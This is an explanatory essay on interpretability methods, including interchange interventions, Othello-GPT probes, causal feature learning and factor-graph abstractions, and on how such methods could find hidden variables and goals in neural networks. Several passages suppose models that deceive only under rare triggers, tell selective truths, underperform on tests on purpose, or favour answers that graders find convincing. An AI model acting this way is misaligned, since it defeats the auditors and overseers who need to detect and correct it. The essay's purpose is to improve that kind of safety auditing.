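# Finding unanticipated variables and goals inside neural networks

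## What hypothesis-driven interpretability tests, and what it can miss

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training objective, but they do not write the rules it follows. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until it performs well. During training, the network learns to compute intermediate quantities, such as the positions of pieces in a board game or whether a sentence contains a negation. Nobody chose these quantities, and the finished network does not come with a list of them.

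Most attempts to list what a network computes start from a guess. A researcher thinks of a quantity that the network might compute, looks for it inside, and checks whether the network behaves as the guess implies. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, call this a hypothesis-testing paradigm. Unsupervised methods instead search a network's internals without candidate concepts, and researchers try to interpret the results afterwards. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, similarly distinguishes concepts that a user specifies in advance from concepts that a method discovers. According to *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), systematic discovery has received comparatively little attention.

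This gap is a problem for safety. A developer who worries that a model has learned an unwanted goal, or a strategy for deceiving its users, can test for the goals and deceptions they think of, but others that nobody has thought of may be just as dangerous.

### Activations, features and causal models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the base version of BERT, an early language model, each list has 768 entries.

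Researchers call the individual entries of an activation vector neurons. One neuron often plays a part in several concepts, and a concept is often spread over many neurons, so researchers look for features. A feature is any direction or pattern in activations that a method treats as one unit of meaning or computation. A direction assigns a weight to each entry, and adding up the weighted entries gives one number that can be high or low.

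As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and alter every small part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. They can account for any output as a long series of multiplications and additions, but people learn little from such an account. Interpretability researchers want a shorter description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network.

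A structural causal model can express such a description as a set of variables, each with an equation that fixes how it depends on the others. For example, a model might have two true-or-false inputs, P and Q; two intermediate variables, V1 and V2, that copy P and Q respectively; and an output, V3, that is true exactly when V1 and V2 are both true. When P is false and Q is true, V3 is false. An intervention overrides one of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. If an experimenter forces V1 to be true and recomputes whatever depends on it, V3 becomes true, although P is still false.

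Interventions also give a working definition of a cause. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) define X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. This definition applies to neural networks too, with activations as the variables and weights supplying the equations. A researcher can therefore intervene on a network and on a three-line algorithm in the same way and compare the results.

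### A hypothesis test, step by step

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on a small network that solves a puzzle from developmental psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or neither does, and "false" otherwise.

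The researcher first proposes a high-level model. The natural one here has two intermediate variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and an output that indicates whether the two agree. The researcher then aligns the model with the network by picking a part of the network, say a group of neurons in the first layer, where "the left pair matches" might be encoded.

The researcher then performs an interchange intervention with a base input and a source input, for example (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). The right answer to both is "true". The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at the chosen place, then runs it on the base, replacing the activations there with the recorded ones. In the high-level model, the same swap leaves the left pair unmatched and the right pair matched, so the predicted answer is "false". The test is demanding because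 neither input produces that answer by itself.

The last step is to repeat this over many pairs and compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts. Chance on this puzzle is about 0.5.

A perfect score on every possible swap is close to what theorists mean by causal abstraction. Write L(x, i) for the state that the network reaches on input x when an experimenter forces some of its activations to the setting i, and H for the same thing in the high-level model. Let τ be the translation from network settings to high-level ones that the alignment supplies. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if

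τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation. It makes no difference, in other words, whether one intervenes on the network and then translates, or translates first and intervenes on the simple model. Trained networks rarely meet this standard exactly, and IIA serves as the graded version.

The definition limits what researchers can discover with it in two ways. First, *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes definitions of this type as declarative, meaning that they determine whether a given high-level model abstracts a given network under a given translation, but do not supply the high-level model. Second, in the theory that Geiger and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction*, an alignment drops some of the network's variables, merges others into groups, and merges values within each group. The definition does not limit how much a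 researcher may drop, as long as the predictions are correct.

### Finding a place for a variable that already has a name

In early versions of the test, researchers chose the alignment by brute force, trying one group of neurons after another and keeping the best. This method can reject a correct hypothesis, as Geiger and colleagues show with a network that computes "P and Q" from inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so the input (1, 1) gives the two hidden neurons the values 0.60 and 1.28. The network then adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

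Suppose a researcher aligns P with the first neuron and takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying P from the source should make the answer "true". The swap sets the first neuron to the source's 0.60 and leaves the second at the base's 0.94. Since 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails. If the researcher instead rotates the axes back by 20 degrees and swaps along the new first axis, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28 in the original coordinates. The total is then 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is above zero, so the hypothesis passes. The network represented P and Q separately in both tests, but the first test failed because it used the wrong coordinates.

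Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the search for the right axes. The researcher chooses the high-level model, a layer, and the number of dimensions to reserve for each variable. DAS starts with some rotation. It rotates the base and source activations, copies the reserved coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. If P is the projection onto the reserved subspace, b the base activation and s the source activation, each swap produces the activation Ps + (I − P)b, which combines the source's component in the subspace with the base's component orthogonal to it.

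On the matching-pairs puzzle, distributed alignment search (DAS) reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.00 in the first layer, where the best alignment from a brute-force search over neurons reached 0.60. A rival high-level model, whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, stayed near chance. So DAS can tell some hypotheses apart, and it finds structure that a search over neurons misses.

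However, in the same paper, a high-level model with only the left-hand comparison scored up to 0.99, even though the fuller model's results suggest that the network also computed the right-hand one. The simpler hypothesis is correct but leaves out half of what the network does, and this can't be detected from the score.

The second experiment used a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word ("taxi" and "car", for instance). DAS found a perfect alignment (IIA 1.00) for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. The researchers then tried to split that subspace and found that it separated almost completely (IIA 0.98) into the identities of the two words. Only this second test showed that the network had stored the words side by side and that the "entailment variable" was a label for the pair.

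They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which do no better than chance on the puzzle. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when it was orders of magnitude larger than the input. With a large enough hidden layer, then, the search can find some agreement with a hypothesis even in a random network. Other researchers have since proved that passing such a test does not always narrow the possible explanations to one.

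Later work requires the investigator to specify less in advance, but it still depends on a guess about what to look for. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) notes that current methods require the investigator to commit to an executable algorithm before anyone has studied the network, even though IIA uses only the algorithm's final answer. The paper's alternative needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, and it performs about as well as supervised alignment on a standard benchmark. For a multiple-choice question, the list is the option labels and the rule is that the source's choice replaces the base's, but the investigator still has to decide that the position of the correct option is worth looking for.

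### Othello: the wrong variable, then a better one

The best-known example of a reasonable guess that was slightly wrong comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips every line of opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random legal games. The training data did not include the board or the rules, but the model learned to name legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this result. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

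To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained on researcher-supplied labels to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the activation's entries, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. Li and colleagues labeled each square "black", "white" or "empty".

The linear probes did poorly, with a lowest error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in a way that appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

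A low error rate shows that the information is present in some form, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A powerful probe might also read the moves out of the activations and reconstruct the board itself. The poor results on the untrained network are evidence against this possibility but do not rule it out.

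So Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed, let the model finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on the information the probe had found, but it isn't evidence that the model stores that information as "black" and "white".

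Othello-GPT does not represent discs as black or white, at least not in a simple form. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts finding a better description while browsing the network's neurons for patterns. Some neurons became active on every other move. One of them responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 during odd-numbered moves, and to the reverse during even-numbered ones. The model has to predict moves for both players, and what is legal for black becomes legal for white if every disc changes colour. The natural variable is therefore whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

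This explains why the linear probes had failed. The same direction stands for "black" on odd moves and "white" on even ones, so no single weighted sum can give the colour on both. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probe computed whose turn it was and combined that with "mine or yours" to recover the colour.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then trained linear probes with the new labels. The error rate fell to 0.4%, compared with 25% for linear probes trained on the colours. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed how the model represented a square, with an average of 0.10 wrong moves, compared with 2.72 without it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports a linear representation of the board, even in a one-layer version of the model. *Revisiting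 the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found further evidence of an internal board representation.

A more recent check makes the colour result look even weaker. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well the board can be predicted from shallow facts about the moves, chiefly which player placed each disc, without simulating any flips. This baseline gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model follows the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" gets 99%, compared with 81% from the same shallow facts. The problem also arises outside board games. Earlier work had reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but Garg found that a classifier given only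 the wording of the conversations scores 92% to 98%. The users in that data were role-played to display those attributes, so the probes neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

I find it hard to see how further tests of "black" and "white" would have led anyone to "mine" and "yours".

The linear test failed and the nonlinear test and the intervention succeeded, but none of these results suggested the better variable. The clue came from looking through neurons without a particular hypothesis. An ordinary linear probe was then enough to confirm the idea.

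Nanda and colleagues found that, besides "mine" and "yours", the model encodes which discs the current move has just turned over. They call this encoding unexpected, and showed by intervention that it affects the predictions. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often reaches the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Interventions on the board still work in these late positions, with 0.11 wrong moves on average, so the model still uses the board variable. But another computation seems to run alongside it, and the researchers could only speculate about what it is.

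### Three kinds of ignorance

Researchers can be ignorant of a network's variables in quite different ways, and hypothesis tests do not help equally with all of them.

Sometimes researchers know which variable they are looking for but not where the network represents it. Li and colleagues, for example, looked for the state of an Othello board in a network's 512-number activation vectors. Probes and DAS are designed for this task and do it well, subject to the cautions about baselines and oversized searches.

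Sometimes the concept is familiar but nobody has thought to test it. Every Othello player can tell "my disc" from "your disc", and training a probe on those labels required no new theory, only the idea of trying them. In principle, researchers could fix this by making more guesses, but there are an enormous number of familiar concepts and ways to combine them. One response is to measure many things at once. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does this for collections of text, using features from sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into a large learned dictionary) to catch the "unknown unknowns" that a researcher would otherwise fail to measure. The paper is about data analysis rather than models' goals, but the difficulty is much the same.

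Sometimes no human concept fits a variable. Clear examples are scarce, because anyone who can describe the variable has already found a concept for it, but there are still reasons to expect such cases. Millière and Buckner stress that a language model may match human performance by completely different means, so concepts from human psychology may not apply to it. The design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has separate parts for known and unknown concepts, with far more places for the unknown ones. This is a design choice, not a measurement, but it suggests that its designers expect a list of named concepts to leave out a lot. It is also hard to tell whether no human concept fits or the right one hasn't been tested yet. The Othello board looked irreducibly nonlinear until someone described it from the right point of view, and the late-game computation may also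 turn out to fit a concept that nobody has tried.

Hypothesis-driven methods could easily miss a network's goals. A goal here is, loosely, an outcome towards which the network's internal computations steer its outputs. Many goals would produce the same behaviour on the training inputs, so the obvious hypothesis, that the network pursues whatever training rewarded, may be wrong. A model trained to give accurate answers might instead favour answers that its graders find convincing, a familiar idea that a team might still neglect to test. Or it might steer by some mixture of cues that correlated with accuracy during training and has no name in any language. A probe for the nearest human concept could then score well and still mislead, much as the "entailment variable" did, and the error would show only on inputs where the mixture no longer tracks the concept.

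Deception is an old concept, and researchers can label examples of lying. But a probe for false statements may not respond to statements that are true but selective, or to deliberate underperformance on a test. These are also familiar ideas, but each needs its own hypothesis. Deceptive strategies also differ in what the model conceals, from whom, and when, and the condition that triggers a strategy might be a pattern that no one would recognise as a concept.

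An interchange intervention reveals a variable only if the base and source inputs give it different values, so no swap will reveal a strategy that is inactive on every input in the test set. Even if a strategy does show up, it may barely affect the average score: if it changes the outcome of one swap in ten thousand, a hypothesis that omits it can still score 99.99%. Researchers usually get their hypotheses from a model's outputs, but these offer little help here, because a model that deceives only under rare conditions produces the same outputs as an honest one nearly all the time.

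## Grouping internal states by their effects

Causal feature learning can start without a named variable. A researcher forces a system into one low-level state after another, records what happens next, and groups together the states that have the same effects. Each group becomes one value of a high-level variable, called a macro variable.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed the idea for images and the behaviour they trigger in a person, an animal or a neuron. Let T be the behaviour, and let man(i) stand for replacing the image with i while leaving the rest of the world alone. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

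P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j)).

Together, these classes make up the causal partition. The definition applies to any system an experimenter can manipulate, so i could also be an activation in a neural network and T the network's output.

Suppose that two neurons are each either off (0) or on (1), and that together they determine how likely the network is to answer "yes":

| State of the two neurons | Probability of "yes" |
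|---|---|
| 00 | 0.1 |
| 01 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 0.1 |

A researcher who tests one neuron at a time finds no effect. If the first neuron is off and the second is equally likely to be off or on, the probability of "yes" is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. If the first neuron is on, the probability is (0.9 + 0.1)/2, which is also 0.5. The same is true of the second neuron. Comparing whole states puts 00 and 11 in one group, where the probability of "yes" is 0.1, and 01 and 10 in another, where it is 0.9. The researcher can then see from the members of each group that the variable is whether the neurons differ, without having proposed it in advance. No linear probe on the two neurons could have separated these groups.

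The grouping depends on which outcome the researcher records. If the network had a second output that copied the first neuron, and the researcher recorded both outputs, all four states would have different effects and the method would return the original list of states.

### What predicts an outcome and what causes it

Experiments can be expensive, so Chalupka and colleagues also define an observational partition, which groups states that predict the same outcome when nobody intervenes. In their main example, a vertical bar and a horizontal bar in an image both predict the behaviour, but only the horizontal bar causes it. A hidden coin flip puts the vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely without acting through the bar. A second coin flip adds the horizontal bar.

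Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads. An observer sees probabilities of 0.1 with no bars, 0.4 with a vertical bar, 0.5 with a horizontal bar and 0.8 with both, which makes four observational classes. When an experimenter draws the bars, the coin still lands heads half the time whatever the image shows. The probability is then 0.25 without a horizontal bar and 0.65 with one, which makes two causal classes. In a neural network, the input text can be a common cause, like the hidden coin. An activation may predict an output because both depend on the same words, even if overwriting the activation would not change the output.

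In this example, each causal class is a union of observational classes. This is nearly always true, by the causal coarsening theorem. An exception would occur if both increases were 0.4. An image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar would then both predict the behaviour with probability 0.5, although forcing them would give 0.3 and 0.7. But if someone drew the model's probabilities at random from a continuous range, such a tie would have probability zero. Chalupka and colleagues also state a stronger version that covers all models sharing a given observational partition. The theorem allows hidden common causes, but it assumes that the variables are discrete, that the outcome comes after the state, and that the state does not already contain the outcome.

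Within a single pass through a network, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the assumption about order holds. The argument about random probabilities is weaker, because training does not choose weights at random. Suppose the outcome is whether the network answers correctly. A well-trained network answers correctly after almost every activation it produces by itself, so nearly all of these activations fall into one observational class. If a researcher copies them into runs on other inputs, many answers will be wrong, and how many depends on the activation. Training has therefore put activations with different effects into the same observational class, a case that the theorem treats as negligible.

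Where the theorem does hold, it reduces the number of experiments needed. The researcher sorts the observed states into observational classes, experiments on one member of each class, and assigns the result to the other members. The researcher then merges classes with the same result and trains a neural network to predict the causal class of new states. As a check, Chalupka and colleagues trained a program to change an image as little as possible while moving it to a different causal class. On images of bars, the changes failed to have the intended effect almost 40% of the time at first, and about 6% of the time after twenty rounds of experiments.

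This version still requires someone to pick out a behaviour. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) removes that requirement by grouping the outcomes as well. Two outcomes belong together if every intervention makes them equally likely. The paper is motivated by a problem similar to the one with hypothesis tests. Neuroscientists usually prepare stimuli that represent their hypotheses about what neurons respond to, and those hypotheses may be wrong. In a simulation of 100 neurons, horizontal bars triggered a pulse of activity and vertical bars triggered a rhythm, each 80% of the time. Half of the neurons did not respond to the images and produced a strong rhythm of their own half the time. From 10,000 images and the responses to them, the method recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response. Ordinary clustering of the recordings would have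 split each kind of response in two because of the rhythm that was unrelated to the images.

### Finding El Niño without labels

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) then applied the method to real data. El Niño is an irregular warming of the equatorial Pacific, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. The data were 13,140 maps of east–west wind and 13,140 matching maps of sea surface temperature, each a running weekly average for a date between 1979 and 2014. The method used no information about when El Niño or La Niña had occurred.

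A neural network first learned to predict the temperature map from the wind map. The method grouped wind maps that led to similar predictions, then grouped temperature maps by how common similar maps were under each group of wind maps. The researchers set the number of groups to four for each type of map. In one temperature group, about 75% of the maps met the usual threshold for El Niño, which is 0.5 °C above normal in a reference region of the Pacific. In another, about 85% met the threshold for La Niña. The El Niño group appeared only when winds near the equator were unusually westerly, and it appeared about a quarter of the time under those winds.

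Standard clustering did not easily match this precision, even with up to 16 clusters. When the researchers shuffled the dates so that winds no longer matched temperatures, the method found neither phenomenon. It had evidently used the relation between wind and temperature, not just striking patterns on the temperature maps.

The study is encouraging, but it does not establish causes. The researchers could not manipulate the winds over the Pacific, so the groups are based on observational data. Sea temperatures also affect the winds, and the coarsening theorem does not cover such feedback. The researchers had to choose the region, the two quantities and the number of groups, and with only two or three groups the method could not pick out El Niño and La Niña precisely. Once the method had found El Niño, they could recognise it using an official index, which an auditor would not have for an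 unfamiliar group of activations.

### Starting from a chosen outcome

Exact matches are rare among continuous quantities such as activations. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) introduces targeted causal reduction, a method for scientific simulations that looks for a weighted sum of low-level variables instead of a set of groups. The researcher chooses an outcome Y and runs the system many times, adding small random shifts to the low-level variables. A shifted variable still responds to its usual causes. Overriding it would cut them off, and if many variables were overridden at once, some overrides would hide the effects of others.

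From these runs, the method learns one set of weights, τ, that combines the low-level variables into a high-level cause Z, and another set, ω, that converts low-level shifts into a shift in Z. It also learns a linear equation for how Y depends on Z. It fits all three so that, on average, the small model's response to shifts matches the full system's as closely as possible. This is an approximate version of the condition for causal abstraction, with the high-level variable learned instead of proposed.

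The two sets of weights can differ. In a chain where X1 affects X2, X2 affects X3, and X3 affects Y, τ puts all its weight on X3, the best place to read the variable, because every effect on Y passes through it. But ω weights all three equally, because the variable can be changed by shifting any of them, with the same effect on Y.

Kekić and colleagues prove that there is only one perfect single-cause solution, up to scale, if the system is linear with Gaussian noise, the outcome does not feed back into the candidate causes, and the shifts reach all the candidates. They also simulated four objects of unequal mass joined by springs, with the diagonal speed of the centre of mass as the outcome. When they asked for two causes, the method returned the horizontal and vertical motion of the centre of mass, and weighted the shifts to each object in proportion to its mass.

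In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) applied a nonlinear version of the method to programs that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. They added random shifts to the force that the programs applied and used total reward as the outcome. The method was not set up to check for a preferred direction, but it showed that one program earned more reward when it swung the pendulum clockwise than when it swung it counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical, and the starting positions were evenly spread.

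The experiment perturbed the program's actions, not its neurons, so it revealed a pattern in behaviour but not what inside the network produced it. Saulus and colleagues note that targeted reduction builds the high-level model around a variable that the researcher already knows. If that variable is reward, the method would miss a goal that had no effect on reward. Methods that learn several linked variables at once avoid this restriction but need other assumptions.

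### Choosing a level of description

If no two states have exactly the same effects, a researcher needs some rule for deciding how much to merge. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, proposes choosing the description with the most effective information. To calculate it, an experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and measures how much the choice of state reveals about what happens next:

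EI = (1/n) Σ D( P(next state | do(s)) ‖ E ).

Here E is the average of the n distributions over next states, the sum runs over all states s, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it never leaves. If the experimenter starts it in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely on average. Starting in state 1, 2 or 3 raises the probability of each of those three states from 1/4 to 1/3, so the divergence is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Starting in state 4 raises the probability of state 4 from 1/4 to 1, so the divergence is 2 bits. The effective information is the average over the four starting states, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

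Merging states 1 to 3 gives a system with two states that always stays in its current state, so its effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase in effective information causal emergence. In this example, merging lowers effective information by leaving fewer states to distinguish, but raises it more by removing the random movement among the first three.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the two scores use different experiments. Choosing equally among the four original states gives each a probability of 1/4, while choosing equally between the two merged states gives state 4 a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. In this example, the change in probabilities accounts for the whole gain. The original system also scores 1 bit with the second set of probabilities, and the merged system scores 0.81 bits with the first set, the same as the original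 system with those probabilities.

In defence, Hoel argues that each model should assign equal probabilities to its states. As in a randomised trial, this separates a state's effects from how often it occurs. Hoel also compares a system's causal structure to a noisy communication channel. A good code uses some of the channel's inputs more than others, and a good coarse description likewise uses some interventions more than others. This defence is reasonable if the score measures how much control an experimenter could have over a system, but it is a much weaker reason to think that the system itself works at the coarser level.

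*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) acknowledges the criticism of uniform interventions and bases a new theory on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects. But the theory still gives equal weight to all the states at each level. In the four-state example, merging states raises one version of the new score from 0.41 to 1. With the original probabilities held fixed, the score would still rise, from 0.41 to 0.81, but only because it divides the information by the maximum possible for that number of states, and merging halves that maximum.

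Eberhardt and Lee also object that effective information can favour merging states with different effects. In one of Hoel's own examples, which has eight states, the description that scores best on this measure merges the first seven. But state 1 never leads directly to state 7, while state 4 leads there two times in seven. Causal feature learning would keep states 1 and 4 separate. Total cholesterol is a merged variable of this kind. Its two main components affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which component went up. An auditor would have the same trouble with a variable that merged a harmless internal state with a dangerous one.

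### From four states to thousands of neurons

None of these studies applied its method to the activations of a large language model, and the definitions do not scale up directly. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, but the 16 states of four on–off neurons can be grouped in more than 10 billion. A thousand such neurons have about 10³⁰¹ states, too many to try. Most of those states would never occur in normal use, so giving them all equal weight would mostly measure how the network behaves when it is broken.

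A practical version would have to sample activations from real inputs, copy them into the network's runs on other inputs, and train a model to predict the effects. Networks are easier to study this way than the Pacific, because researchers can run as many interventions as their computing resources allow. For the 768 numbers in one BERT activation, linear targeted reduction requires at least 768 independent shifts, each repeated on many inputs. This is feasible, but the proof that the answer is unique assumes a linear system.

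Causal feature learning also needs the network's states to fall into fairly few groups with similar effects, which may not be the case. Chalupka and colleagues warn in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* that macro variables may be little or no coarser than the original states. If the outcome is the full distribution over next words, almost every activation might end up in its own group. A narrower outcome would produce fewer groups but could hide important differences. For example, if the researcher looks only at the next word, an activation that makes a model lie ten sentences later could land in the same group as a harmless one.

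### Learning from a hypothesis that fails

A less ambitious approach starts with an incomplete hypothesis and looks for a pattern in its failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this with interchange interventions in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They swap activations between pairs of inputs and record the pairs for which the hypothesis correctly predicts the results in both directions. They then search for large sets of inputs, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs pass.

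Their clearest test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, which they fine-tuned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The initial hypothesis included only the final answer, with no intermediate variables. Distributed alignment search found a place in the network where swaps matched this hypothesis about 78% of the time. The inputs then fell into two buckets, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true, so "A and B" was the variable missing from the hypothesis. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a place that represents only C can look like one that represents the answer.

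The researchers added this variable and repeated the procedure, which then picked out A. The final model shows that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)". The two formulas give the same answer on every input, so no test of the network's outputs could have distinguished them.

The results on larger models are more modest. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct had to recall details from a list of ten similar statements, and the hypothesis was that it finds the right statement by its position. The buckets showed that the hypothesis holds near the start and end of the list but not in the middle, which earlier researchers had already found by hand. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team studied a set of directions that was supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. Swaps succeeded only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% within buckets of mainly English-speaking or Spanish-speaking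 cities. The failures revealed a poor alignment between the directions and the language variable rather than a new variable.

So failures can point to a missing variable, at least in a small logic task. But as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the method needs a task and a candidate abstraction before it can start, and they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. Someone also has to recognise what the inputs in a bucket have in common. The procedure also begins by discarding every input the model gets wrong, which is a problem when looking for hidden goals. Discarding these inputs keeps ordinary mistakes from looking like failures of the hypothesis, but if a hidden goal sometimes makes a model give wrong answers, an auditor would most want to keep those inputs.

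## Learning a high-level causal model from activations

Saulus and colleagues learn a small structural causal model from recordings of a system's low-level variables, such as the neurons in a network. Their method requires neither a candidate abstraction nor a chosen outcome.

A search this open has too many possible answers unless some assumption narrows it. Saulus and colleagues assume that the low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of intermediate variables, called factors, which become the variables of the high-level model.

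### Factor graphs

*Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs* (Lopez, Hütter et al., 2022) introduced the idea in biology, to find out which genes influence which others. Genes tend to act in groups, so many share the same causes and effects, and one factor can stand for a whole group. In a factor graph, arrows run only from variables to factors or from factors to variables, and never form a loop.

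Take five neurons. X1 and X2 feed the factor Z1, while X2 and X3 feed Z2. Z1 drives X4, and Z2 drives X5. Leaving out the factors gives a plain record of which neurons influence which, with 1 for an influence and 0 for none:

| From | To X4 | To X5 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 |

The full matrix, A, has five rows and five columns, but all its other entries are 0. Two smaller matrices generate it. Q records which neurons feed which factors, and R records which neurons each factor drives. They combine as

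A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ,

where neuron i influences neuron j if i feeds at least one factor that drives j. This is matrix multiplication with "and" in place of times and "or" in place of plus. The smallest number of factors that can reproduce A is its Boolean rank, which is 2 here.

The restriction makes the search much smaller. 96 neurons have 9,120 possible arrows among them, but with three factors there are only 288 neuron-factor pairs to decide. The restriction also gives some protection against noise. A factor with ten inputs and ten outputs accounts for 100 arrows. If noise hides one of them, no single factor can produce exactly the remaining 99, so limiting the number of factors favors restoring the missing arrow. Lopez and colleagues proved that in large random factor graphs, adding or removing one arrow almost always raises the Boolean rank.

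### From factors to a causal abstraction

Lopez and colleagues used factors to find the graph over genes. Saulus and colleagues adapted the same algorithm and proved that the factors themselves form a causal abstraction of the variables below them.

The proof uses two maps. The state map, τ, turns neuron values into factor values by applying each factor's equation. The intervention map, ω, turns a change to the neurons into a change to the high-level equations.

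Suppose that Z1 = X1 + X2, Z2 = X2 + X3, X4 = 2 × Z1 and X5 = Z2. Suppose also that X4 and X5 feed a third factor, Z3 = X4 + X5, which drives a sixth neuron. The high-level model then has arrows from Z1 and Z2 to Z3, with the equation Z3 = 2 × Z1 + Z2. If X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X3 = 3, then Z1 = 3, Z2 = 5 and Z3 = 11.

Now an experimenter forces X4 to 0. In the network, Z3 becomes 0 + 5 = 5. In the high-level model, ω replaces the part of Z3's equation that passed through X4, which leaves Z3 = 0 + Z2, also 5. According to the theorem, the two routes always agree:

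τ(L(u, i)) = H(u, ω(i)).

Here i is any permitted set of forced neuron values, and u is the context, meaning whatever enters the system from outside, such as a network's input. L and H give the states that the low-level and high-level models reach. The agreement holds for each context separately, so it holds for any distribution of inputs.

The theorem does not show how to set a factor to a chosen value. Forcing X2, for example, changes both Z1 and Z2, so an experimenter who wanted to change only Z1 would have to use X1.

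It also assumes the hardest part, that each factor keeps everything about its inputs that matters later. Real summaries often lose something, as total cholesterol does. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) lets a merged value stand for a probability distribution over the original values, so the lost detail is treated as randomness. This makes lossy summaries usable for prediction, but an auditor would still not know which original state the network was in.

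### Anchors

An auditor has to infer the factors from recordings of neurons, and can do so if the recordings yield the table above. X1's row contains only X4, and X3's row contains only X5. X2's row contains both, so it could be a combination of the other two. Saulus and colleagues call the rows for X1 and X3 minimal because no smaller non-empty row fits inside them. Each minimal row shows what one factor drives, and the columns show what feeds that factor. X4's column lists X1 and X2, and X5's lists X2 and X3, so the original factor graph has one factor running from X1 and X2 to X4 and another from X2 and X3 to X5.

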